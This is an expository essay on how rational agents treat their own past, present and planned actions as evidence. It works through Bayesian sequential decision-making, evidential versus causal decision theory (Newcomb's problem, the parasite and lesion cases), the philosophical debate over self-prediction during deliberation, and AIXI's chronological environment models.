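# How rational agents update beliefs on their own planned actions in sequential decisions

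## Histories, plans and what an action can tell the agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what will follow from them. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that action. When an agent acts repeatedly in a world it is part of, it isn't obvious where those probabilities should come from.

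Actions have causes as well as effects, so an agent can learn about the world from what it does. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which can be a way of procrastinating and also a sign that the air in the room is bad. Someone who notices herself doing this learns something about the air, although looking at the pictures did not affect it. Should she take that into account while she is still deciding whether to look? An agent can treat its own actions as inputs that it sets from outside, as evidence about the world, or as events to predict like any others. It can also treat a past action differently from the one it is about to take, or from one it plans to take later. These choices change what the agent expects, and sometimes what it does.

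### The loop of actions and percepts

The usual formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning from reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and usually a numerical reward. The *history* is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward.

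Two functions drive the loop. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ takes any possible history $h$ and returns the next action, or odds over actions, written $\pi(a\mid h)$. The environment $\nu$ takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept, $\nu(e\mid ha)$. A policy covers every history, including the many that will never come about, so it is a complete plan and not just a list of moves. Multiplying the two functions step by step gives the probability of a whole history:

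$$P(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,\nu(e_k\mid h_ka_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the history before step $k$. The environment alone gives no such number. It has odds for percepts once something else supplies the actions, and it has no odds for the actions at all.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, add the condition that an environment's percepts before step $n$ are unaffected by the action at step $n$. The condition still allows an action to be evidence about earlier events, and most of the puzzles about one's own actions arise from this difference between affecting the past and being evidence about it.

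### Learning which environment it is

The agent usually doesn't know the true environment. A Bayesian agent therefore starts with a list of candidate environments and gives each a prior weight, with the weights adding up to one. It predicts with the weighted average, called a *mixture*:

$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid ha).$$

After each percept it corrects the weights by Bayes' rule, raising those candidates that gave the percept a higher probability than the average did:

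$$w(\nu\mid hae)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi(e\mid ha)}.$$

Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is generous and 0.2 if it is stingy, and the agent starts with weight 0.5 on each possibility. Under the mixture, the chance of a payout is 0.5. If the machine pays, the weight on "generous" becomes $0.5\times0.8/0.5=0.8$, and the chance of a second payout becomes $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. The payout changed the weights, but pulling the lever did not, because in this rule the action only determines which percept probabilities to use.

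This kind of learning works well if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Veness and colleagues prove that if the true environment has prior weight $w$, the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions, summed over all steps, never exceed $-\ln w$, whatever actions the agent takes. For the slot machine, this bound is about 0.69 however long the agent plays, so the errors must shrink toward zero. The condition that the true environment has positive prior weight is called a *grain of truth*. It matters because, as Leike points out, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the agent sees.

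### The value of a plan

To compare plans the agent needs a *value function*, the expected future reward of following a policy from a given history. It has a recursive form:

$$V^\pi(h)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha)\,\big[r(e)+V^\pi(hae)\big],$$

where $r(e)$ is the reward in percept $e$, and the value is zero once the agent's lifetime is over. In words, the value now is the expected reward of this step plus the expected value of the history in which the agent will then find itself. For the best plan, replace the average over actions by a maximum. The calculation then alternates between taking the best action and averaging over percepts, and the agent can work it out backwards from the last step. This is *sequential planning*: the agent computes the best action now on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

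Suppose the slot-machine player also has a safe option that pays 0.55 per step. With one step left and no information about the machine, the agent should take the safe option, since the machine's expected reward is only 0.5. With two steps left, it should play the machine first. If it wins, it plays again and expects 0.68; if it loses, it takes the safe 0.55. Playing first is therefore worth $0.5\times(1+0.68)+0.5\times(0+0.55)=1.115$, against 1.10 for taking the safe option twice. The first play gives up 0.05 in expected reward, but what the agent learns from it raises the expected reward of the second step by 0.065, from 0.55 to 0.615. The net gain is 0.015. The calculation needs no separate bonus for curiosity, because the recursion already uses the weights that the agent will have after each possible percept.

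The recursion assumes that the agent will carry out its own plan. Everitt and colleagues call a plan *time consistent* if the agent, on reaching any later history, still prefers the action that the plan assigned to that history. A plan can fail this condition simply because the agent's horizon moves. For example, an agent that always looks exactly ten steps ahead has a new horizon at each step, so it may abandon at step two what it planned at step one. A fixed lifetime removes this cause of inconsistency, but not every cause.

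### Conditioning and intervening

So far we have taken the probabilities $\nu(e\mid ha)$ as given. That is reasonable for a chess program, which is not part of the board and affects it only through its moves. Leonard Savage's classic framework for single decisions also takes as given a distribution $P_a$ over outcomes for each act $a$. The agent picks the act with the largest $\sum_e P_a(e)\,u(e)$, where $u$ is utility.

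Suppose there is a *hidden state* $s$, a fact that the agent can't observe and that may influence both its action and the percept it then receives. Everitt and colleagues define the agent's model as the joint probability of state, action and percept, which is the product of three factors: the probability of the state, $P(s)$; the probability of the action given the state, $P(a\mid s)$; and the probability of the percept given both, $P(e\mid s,a)$.

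Nothing in this model carries the label $P_a$. There are two natural ways to get it. The agent can *condition* on the action, treating it as a piece of news like any other:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a).$$

Or it can *intervene*, in the sense that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave to the word. It then strikes out the factor $P(a\mid s)$, as though something outside the model had set the action, and leaves the action's causes as they were:

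$$P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

Both formulas average the probability of the percept given the state and the action. They differ only in the weights, which are $P(s\mid a)$ in one and $P(s)$ in the other. Either result can serve as $P_a$ in Savage's rule, so the rule doesn't determine which formula to use.

Intervening also requires more information than conditioning. A joint distribution is enough to compute $P(e\mid a)$, but $P(e\mid do(a))$ is undefined until someone specifies what causes what. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of a philosophy course text, counts this as an advantage of conditioning, since philosophers understand probabilistic dependence much better than causation.

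Choosing by the first formula is *evidential decision theory*, classically stated in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Choosing by the second is *causal decision theory*, which has several versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They replaced the conditional probability of a state with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would hold". Brian Skyrms and Lewis then dropped the conditionals and averaged over the possible states of whatever the agent cannot influence, weighting each by its unconditional probability. The intervention formula has the same form. In 1999, James Joyce proved a theorem that derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences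 and yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

Gibbard and Harper described the disagreement as one between the evidential formula, which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and the causal formula, which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. An act that scores well on one usually scores well on the other.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case where they differ is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

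The hidden state is the content of the opaque box. Suppose the agent starts with probability 0.5 that the box is full, and the predictor errs one time in a hundred. Conditioning on one-boxing raises that probability to 0.99, and conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 0.01, so the evidential values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Under intervention the probability stays at 0.5, so the causal values are $500,000 and $501,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box and the causal agent takes both. The causal agent's margin is exactly $1,000 whatever it believes about the box, because two-boxing adds $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. With these payoffs and this prior, the evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

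People who favour one-boxing argue that one-boxers end up rich. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* replies with an analogy. Two buttons are labelled "blonde" and "dark", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Nearly everybody who presses "blonde" gets rich, but that gives dark-haired people no reason to press it, since they never had a chance at the million. The same text also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and nearly half favoured neither.

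Some causal theorists grant that it is rational to make oneself into the kind of person who one-boxes, if there is time before the prediction, but they hold that one-boxing itself is still irrational once the prediction has been made.

### The parasite problem

In the second case, most people have the opposite intuition. The parasite toxoplasma makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Somebody hands the agent a kitten that is pleasant to pet and can't infect anyone. But infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so petting is a sign of infection. Philosophers used to tell this story with a gene that causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes. Everitt and colleagues prefer the parasite, because everyone now knows that smoking does cause cancer.

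In this example, half of all agents have the parasite. Infection lowers utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. An infected agent pets with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. An evidential agent conditions on its action. Petting raises the probability of infection to 0.8, so its expected utility is $0.8\times(-9)+0.2\times1=-7$. Not petting lowers the probability to 0.2, which gives $0.2\times(-10)+0.8\times0=-2$, so the evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent treats its action as an intervention, which leaves the probability of infection at 0.5. The expected utilities are then $-4$ for petting and $-5$ for not petting, so the causal agent pets the kitten.

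| Problem | Action | Value when conditioning | Value when intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Newcomb | take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Parasite | pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Parasite | refuse | −2 | −5 |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers get more utility. By that standard, one should take one box in Newcomb's problem and pet the kitten, but neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends both. A causal theorist would reject the standard for Newcomb's problem because the set-up rewards irrational people, so the comparison does little to settle which theory is right. It does show that many people have opposite intuitions about the two problems, even though the problems have the same formal structure.

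### When an action is evidence

Both disagreements depend on a single fact: in each problem $P(s\mid a)$ differs from $P(s)$. By Bayes' rule, with the history $h$ now included,

$$P(s\mid h,a)=P(s\mid h)\,\frac{P(a\mid s,h)}{P(a\mid h)},\qquad P(a\mid h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid h)\,P(a\mid s',h).$$

The agent's belief in $s$ does not change exactly when the fraction equals one, meaning that the action is as likely in $s$ as it is on average. The beliefs in all states stay the same if and only if the action is equally likely in every state the agent thinks possible. So an action is evidence about a hidden state only if its probability, given the history, varies with that state.

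An agent assigns a prior of 0.5 to each of two states. If it would take an action with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.1 in the second, then taking the action raises its belief in the first state to $0.45/(0.45+0.05)=0.9$. If the probability is 0.5 in both states, the belief stays at $0.25/(0.25+0.25)=0.5$, and a probability of 0.9 in both states gives the same result. An action is informative only if its probability differs between states, however rare or common the action is. The updated belief also depends on the prior. If the first state had a prior of 0.01, the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the belief only to about 0.08.

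Whether an action gives the agent new evidence depends on what its history already includes. In the parasite story, the infection presumably works through an urge to pet the kitten, which the agent can notice. Once the agent has noticed the urge or its absence, that feeling is part of its history, and infected and healthy agents with the same feeling may be equally likely to pet. The action then adds no evidence, $P(s\mid h,a)=P(s\mid h)$, and the evidential agent pets the kitten too. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory. It succeeds only to the extent that the agent can feel everything that links the parasite to the choice. It is also harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor predicts the choice itself rather than a craving that comes before it.

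An agent that is certain what it will do learns nothing from doing it, because the action has probability one in every state it thinks possible. Its other actions have probability zero, so conditioning on them is undefined. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give every action some positive probability in every hidden state, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic. Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its own actions at all.

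### What a sequence of decisions adds

Over many steps the same choice comes up in the updating of the weights. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set two rules side by side. In the first, the hypotheses are environments and only percepts move the weights, as with the slot machine. In the second, each hypothesis $\lambda$ also gives probabilities for the agent's own actions, and the agent updates twice per step. The first update is on the action,

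$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

and the second is on the percept, as before. Here $\rho$ is the mixture of these wider hypotheses. Its odds for the next action, $\rho(a\mid h)$, are the agent's *self-model*, and its odds for the next percept, $\rho(e\mid ha)$, are its *environment model*. Under the second rule an action can alter a prediction in two ways: through its effects within each hypothesis, and through the weights. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the second of these for an agent of this type. Hypotheses that made the agent's actions likely gain weight, and they then count for more when it predicts percepts.

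Agents can also differ in whether they treat their *past* actions as evidence. Suppose an agent petted a kitten yesterday and has no evidence from symptoms either way. If it updates only on percepts, it still puts the chance of infection at 0.5. If it also updates on its actions, it puts the chance at 0.8. In the sequential rules that Everitt and colleagues define, causal and evidential agents both count past actions as evidence and differ only on actions not yet taken.

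An agent could also update on actions that it only plans. For example, its intention to refuse any kitten it meets tomorrow might already be evidence that it is healthy today. Wyeth and Hutter call it arguably short-sighted for an agent to condition on its next action and ignore the later ones it intends. But the agent may never meet a kitten, and it is strange to treat a refusal that never happens as evidence of health.

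Finally, the agent's calculation has to account for its own later choices. The maximum in the value recursion assumes that it will choose well tomorrow. But an agent with a self-model also has probabilities for what it will do, and these may favor worse choices. Perhaps it has petted four kittens out of five, each time against its better judgment. It could plan to refuse tomorrow and choose today's action to fit that plan, or it could choose only today's action and use the self-model to predict the rest, which is *one-step planning*. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the self-model has learned to predict the choices that planning would pick.

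## Can a deliberating agent give odds on its own choice?

When an evidential agent conditions on an action by Bayes' rule, it divides by $P(a\mid h)$, its own probability of taking that action. The evidential values for Newcomb's problem and the parasite problem therefore depend on the agent having such a probability. Some philosophers deny that an agent can have, or at least use, one while it is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

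*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He may well be right, but he is speculating about something that is his to decide. It is less clear whether his mistake is giving odds on his own choice or how he uses those odds.

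### A weak thesis and a strong one

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis, that an agent choosing among options gives none of them probability 0 or 1, from the strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Most defenders apply these theses only to the current choice, so the agent may still predict its later choices and other people's.

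Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects to the way Rabinowicz states the weak thesis, because something can have probability zero and still be possible. If somebody tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to settle there. Levi's own version of the thesis requires only that each option be a serious possibility for the agent, whatever its probability.

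Levi also corrects Rabinowicz's reading of the strong thesis, which was that odds on one's own options are incoherent. Levi says a deliberating agent could have such odds, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" and the agent should not use them to compute expected values. This makes the strong thesis a rule about good decision models, which is harder to refute by pointing to people who do predict their own choices.

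### Spohn: the odds do no work

The principle that a decision model must not contain probabilities for acts, explicitly or implicitly, goes back to Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). Spohn's main reason is that such probabilities play no part in choosing. Savage's rule ranks acts by expected utility, and the probability of an act doesn't enter into its expected utility. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, with everything else fixed, leaves the ranking unchanged. Nobody could infer an agent's act probabilities from its choices or preferences, so Spohn sees no sense in attributing them to the agent.

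People say things like "it's very unlikely that I shall wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn reads this as a prediction about circumstances, namely that the weather will probably stay cold and nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to wear shorts. Once he has to decide whether to wear them, the remark is out of place.

The ban on *implicit* probabilities has a large consequence. Suppose that some event $E$ is more likely if the agent does $A$ than if it doesn't. Then the probability calculus gives

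$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \neg A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid\neg A)}.$$

In the parasite problem, the probability of infection was 0.5 overall, 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given refusal. Those three numbers fix the probability of petting at $0.3/0.6=0.5$. To avoid having odds on petting, the agent must give up one of the three, and Spohn gives up the overall probability of infection. So while the agent is deciding whether to pet the kitten, the agent can have no opinion on whether it is itself infected, even if it knows that half of all agents are. This seems to me the least attractive part of the view.

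Denying the agent odds on its own choice also affects causal decision theory. The intervention formula weights hidden states by $P(s)$, which the agent no longer has. The conditioning formula uses $P(s\mid a)$, which can remain available if the agent has it directly and doesn't derive it from other probabilities. Levi makes a related point about Newcomb's problem. He reads the predictor's stated reliability as the probability of a choice given a prediction. To get the probability of a prediction given a choice, the agent needs unconditional odds on the predictions, and these, combined with the reliability, imply odds on its own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and can't be used to decide between causal decision theory and its rivals.

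### Betting on one's own act

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) starts from Frank Ramsey's method of measuring a degree of belief by the bets a person would accept. Somebody who is 70% confident of rain will pay up to 70 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. The ratio of price to prize, here 0.7, is the *betting rate*. The method works because holding the ticket does not affect whether it rains.

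Spohn's second argument is that the method fails for one's own acts. Rabinowicz reconstructs it with an act that is worth 4 less than the alternative. Suppose running is worth 6 to the agent and staying in is worth 10, and someone offers tickets that pay out if the agent runs. The first two rows use Rabinowicz's prices.

| Price of ticket | Prize | Betting rate | Value of buying and running | Does the agent buy? |
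|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 6 + 5 = 11 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 6 + 2 = 8 | no |
| 94 | 100 | 0.94 | 6 + 6 = 12 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 6 + 3 = 9 | no |

The agent buys a ticket whenever the net gain exceeds 4, because it can then run and collect. It therefore takes one ticket and refuses another at the same rate of 0.67. It also refuses a ticket at 0.25 and takes one at 0.94, whereas it would do the reverse if the tickets measured a 0.7 degree of belief that it would run. Its purchases show how much money it would take to get it to run, but not how likely it thought it was to run.

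Rabinowicz finds a gap in this argument. The agent buys the first ticket only if it is sure that it will then run. If it is sure because it trusts its own rationality, it already has extreme odds on its acts, which the weak thesis forbids. A more careful version assumes only that the offer of a ticket makes running more likely. But this version would also rule out odds on a run next month, and Levi, like most people, thinks we can predict our own later actions. Rabinowicz considers a repair in which the agent forgets the ticket as soon as it has bought it. The agent can then have odds on next month's run, but the argument still applies when it decides on the ticket and the run at the same moment, because it has no time to forget.

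Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rate for its options, but he denies that it therefore has no probability for them. If offering a bet changes the belief it was supposed to measure, the bet is a poor measure, but the agent may still have a belief. He describes a better method, in which the agent names a price for a ticket that pays 100 if it runs. It must then buy or sell the ticket at that price, whichever the other party demands, and it has no idea which that will be. If its probability of running is 0.3, a price of 30 gives either side an expected gain of zero. At 40, having to buy would mean an expected loss of 10, so an agent that guards against the worst case refuses that price. Since the agent doesn't know which side it will be on, the arrangement gives it no motive to run or to stay in. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that the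 method would hardly ever work in practice.

### Levi: nothing left to choose

Levi considers a bet on the better option instead. Staying in is worth 10 and running is worth 6, and a ticket now pays 100 if the agent stays in. At a price of 99, buying the ticket and staying in is worth 11. The agent loses nothing by buying the ticket and staying in at any price up to 100, so its betting rate for staying in is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will stay in.

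The next premise, from Levi's weak thesis, is that an option is not feasible if the agent is sure it won't take it. Running is therefore not feasible, and the same reasoning rules out every inferior option in every decision. A theory of rational choice is supposed to tell the agent which feasible options to reject, but there would never be any to reject. Levi avoids this result by denying that a deliberating agent can give odds on its own options.

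Rabinowicz objects to the step from the package to the ticket. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent could be happy to stay in *and* hold the ticket, yet be wary of paying 99 for the ticket considered alone. Levi replied in 2007 that the package is by hypothesis one of the agent's options, so the agent cannot doubt that it would carry it out. If the agent has to consider the ticket alone, as though it had no control over the run, it is no longer deliberating about the run.

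I think Levi is right about the package, but the reply doesn't establish the strong thesis. As Levi himself says, the argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, and Rabinowicz gives up that equation. The feasibility premise is also open to doubt. Someone can be sure she won't quit her job today because she is sure she won't consider it. As Rabinowicz notes, she can still believe that she might quit if she gave it serious thought.

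### When the odds change the values

The remaining objection is Spohn's charge that these odds are useless. Rabinowicz answers that the agent had evidence about its choice before it began to deliberate, and that starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence, so the agent needs a reason to discard the odds. The odds could also save effort, since an unattractive option that the agent will almost certainly reject deserves little thought.

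James Joyce, in a 2002 reply to Levi that Liu and Price quote at length, argues that agents need beliefs about what they will decide. To see an act as under its control, an agent must believe that deciding on the act will bring it about, and Joyce thinks this requires beliefs about the decision itself. These beliefs are unusual in being self-fulfilling, since becoming sure that one will do something is part of deciding to do it. But he agrees with Spohn that act probabilities drop out of expected utilities, and he says it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives something like a counterexample to that last claim in Bob, who enjoys doing the opposite of what anyone predicts and so has good reason to take predictions into account. But if Bob consults his own forecast, he can't get it right, because he refrains whenever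 he gives the act a probability of 50% or more and acts whenever he gives it less.

*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) describes a case without any such perversity, taken from the philosopher Andy Egan. The agent has a chance to shoot a king whose death would improve matters. However, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss, and also tends to give them the nerve to shoot. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it, and not shooting is worth 0.

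If the probability of the lesion is 0.3, the causal value of shooting is $0.7\times10-0.3\times10=4$, so the agent leans towards shooting. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so an agent convinced it will shoot should value shooting at $0.25\times10-0.75\times10=-5$, which makes holding fire look better. If it becomes convinced that it will hold fire, the probability of the lesion falls to 0.125 and the value of shooting rises to 7.5, so shooting now looks better.

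The agent's odds on its own act, $P(S)$, enter through its belief in the lesion, $L$:

$$P(L)=0.75\,P(S)+0.125\,(1-P(S)).$$

The two acts are equally good when $P(L)=0.5$, which happens at $P(S)=0.6$. Joyce thinks a causal agent shouldn't act on its first calculation, because that calculation leaves out what the agent knows about which way it is leaning. The agent should keep revising its odds until they no longer change the values of the acts. It may then choose either act.

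The figure of 0.6 comes from holding fixed the probability of the lesion given each act. If the agent holds fixed the 70% and 10% shooting rates instead, it settles at $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.1=0.4$. Joyce prefers the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first.

Rabinowicz reports Spohn's response to examples of this type, which was that they turn decision theory into a theory of the deliberation process, an entirely different thing. That response seems too quick here, because $P(L)$ appears in the causal formula itself. If Spohn denies the agent any such probability, as his principle demands, the intervention formula can't assign a value to shooting.

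### Missing credences and what the word means

Alan Hájek (2016) argues against the thesis that deliberating agents can't have credences (degrees of belief) about their own choices, focusing on the gaps this would leave in their beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. His credences would also have to vanish when he starts to deliberate and return when he stops, although Bayesians hold that credences change only in response to evidence. He also finds it odd that onlookers could estimate what he will do while he can't, even though he has better evidence. Liu and Price quote and answer these objections in *Heart of DARCness* (2019).

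Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common in anyone who takes time to think. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, then learned something important over lunch and is still thinking it through. It would be misleading to report her as still 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet. The comparison is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence and someone who merely begins to deliberate has none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and explain it by what philosophers call *transparency*. A person asked whether she believes it is raining thinks about the weather, not about herself. When asked what she is going to do, she thinks about what would be best to do. In both cases she answers by making up her mind, and this takes the place of the inquiry an onlooker would make.

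On their account, much of the disagreement is about words. If a man's phone keeps estimating what he will do next from his messages and purchases, whether he has credences about his present choice depends on whether the phone counts as part of him. Similarly, Ramsey doesn't call anything a belief about one's present act until one has formed an intention, whereas Joyce calls the growing intention a belief. Both allow a deliberating agent to set aside evidence about what it usually does.

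The diagnosis fits Ramsey and Joyce well. It is less useful to someone designing an agent, because a formula either contains $P(a\mid h)$ or doesn't, and the two kinds of formula lead to different behaviour in the lesion case.

### Predicting the later steps

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, answers Hájek with harder choices than wine or holidays. She considers running a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but without that belief, it's hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Suppose instead that she always keeps her resolutions, but entry is by lottery and 30% of applicants get in. The odds are the same, but the outcome is up to her only in the first case, and it would be a mistake to treat the two cases alike. She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule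 it out, because someone who ignores a poor record will prepare badly.

Still, months of training consist mostly of *later* choices, which Levi already lets an agent predict. Suppose finishing the marathon is worth 10, giving up halfway is worth −5, and not entering is worth 0. An agent that assumes it will persevere expects 10 and enters. If it instead uses its record, which gives it a 0.3 chance of finishing, it expects $0.3\times10-0.7\times5=-0.5$ and stays out. So in a sequence of decisions, how an agent treats its own future acts can determine its present choice, even if everybody agrees that it can't give odds on the present act.

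Rabinowicz gives a small game in which a player has to predict their own later choice. Player X can stop at once, which gives both players 9, or continue. If X continues, player Y can stop, which gives both 0, or pass the move back to X, who then chooses between 0 and 10 for both. Continuing at the start is worthwhile only if X is more than 90% sure that Y will pass the move back and that X will then choose the 10.

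Levi also concludes that choosing step by step is not equivalent to choosing a complete strategy at the outset, though decision theorists often assume it is. At the first step, only the first move is an option. The agent can predict its later moves but can't yet choose them.

### Conditioning on what one won't do

In the formal models, the dispute is over whether to define conditional probability as a ratio or take it as primitive. If it is a ratio, $P(e\mid a)=P(e,a)/P(a)$, the agent needs a positive probability for the act. Jeffrey's evidential theory has this form and treats acts as propositions in the same distribution as everything else. Taking conditional probability as primitive removes this requirement. Ramsey thought it evidently possible to have a degree of belief in $q$ given $p$ with no definite belief in $p$. In Peter Fishburn's model, which Spohn favours, each act has its own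 distribution over consequences and there is no distribution over acts. The environment model $\nu(e\mid ha)$ works the same way, so AIXI, the agent of the next section, has no odds on its own acts.

However, primitive conditional probabilities can still determine the odds of an act. Rabinowicz shows that if an agent has the probabilities of a consequence given the act and given its absence, and of the act given the consequence and given its absence, then two equations in two unknowns usually fix the probability of the act. In the parasite problem, the four numbers are 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, which again make petting 50% likely. An agent without odds must therefore leave out one of these probabilities, such as how often infected agents pet kittens, but the evidential agent used that information to learn that petting is a bad sign.

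Everitt and colleagues require every action to have positive probability, which keeps the ratio defined. This requirement is stronger than Levi's weak thesis, because an option could be a serious possibility and still have probability zero, which would make its ratio 0/0. Joyce has a similar requirement for deliberation. His example of a revision rule multiplies an act's probability by its value relative to the current average, so an act with probability zero would stay at zero no matter how good it later looked. He therefore doesn't let the agent drop a poor option to zero in one step.

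An agent that is certain of its choice can still evaluate the alternatives with the intervention formula, provided that its model specifies what each act yields in each state and doesn't derive this from ratios of probabilities. Suppose the agent is sure it will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and so gives the million a probability of 0.99. The formula gives a value of $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both, so the agent can see that it would gain $1,000 by taking both, even though it is sure it won't. The conditioning formula gives no value for taking both boxes.

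The usual solution is to allow a small chance that the agent slips, a "grain of uncertainty" that returns in the case of the twins. A slip is then evidence about the state only if its probability differs between states. Suppose an agent almost always refuses to pet the kitten, whether or not it is infected, and starts with a 0.5 probability of infection. Refusing then tells it almost nothing and is worth about −5. If infected agents slip and pet the kitten 8 times in 10,000 and healthy agents do so twice in 10,000, petting indicates infection with probability 0.8 and is worth −7, so the agent refuses. If both slip equally often, petting is worth −4, and the agent should pet the kitten. The decision depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities, and an agent that has never slipped has no record to estimate it from.

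## AIXI treats actions as inputs that carry no evidence

AIXI is an agent that assigns no probabilities to its own actions, so it never estimates how often it will fail to act as planned. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and developed it further in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI initially assumes only that some program could generate its environment, and it learns and plans to maximize its expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI "the standard approach to general reinforcement learning", and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Hutter co-wrote both works,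 but researchers outside his group have also based their own agents on AIXI.

### Probabilities of percepts, given actions

The probability of a whole history is a product of policy factors and environment factors. AIXI's hypotheses contain only the environment factors:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_ka_k).$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ percepts, $a_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ actions, and the double bar means "if the agent takes these actions". For each sequence of actions, the probabilities of all the percept sequences add up to one, but the model assigns no probability to the actions themselves. With two possible actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 action sequences, and the model has a separate distribution over percepts for each.

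A double-bar probability differs from an ordinary conditional probability. Suppose a gambler pulls a lever that pays half the time. If it pays, he pulls it again, and if it doesn't, he switches to another lever. An onlooker who learns only that he pulled the same lever twice can conclude that the first pull paid, so the ordinary conditional probability that the first pull paid, given both actions, is 1. The double-bar probability is 0.5, because it is the chance that the first pull pays if somebody fixes both pulls in advance.

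Hutter requires every environment to be *chronological*, which means that no percept depends on a later action. In symbols,

$$\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\nu(e_{1:t-1}\,\|\,a_{1:t-1}).$$

The left side sums over every possible value of the latest percept, and the right side doesn't contain the latest action $a_t$. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes. In each cycle the agent writes an action on one tape, then the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each also has a work tape that the other can't read.

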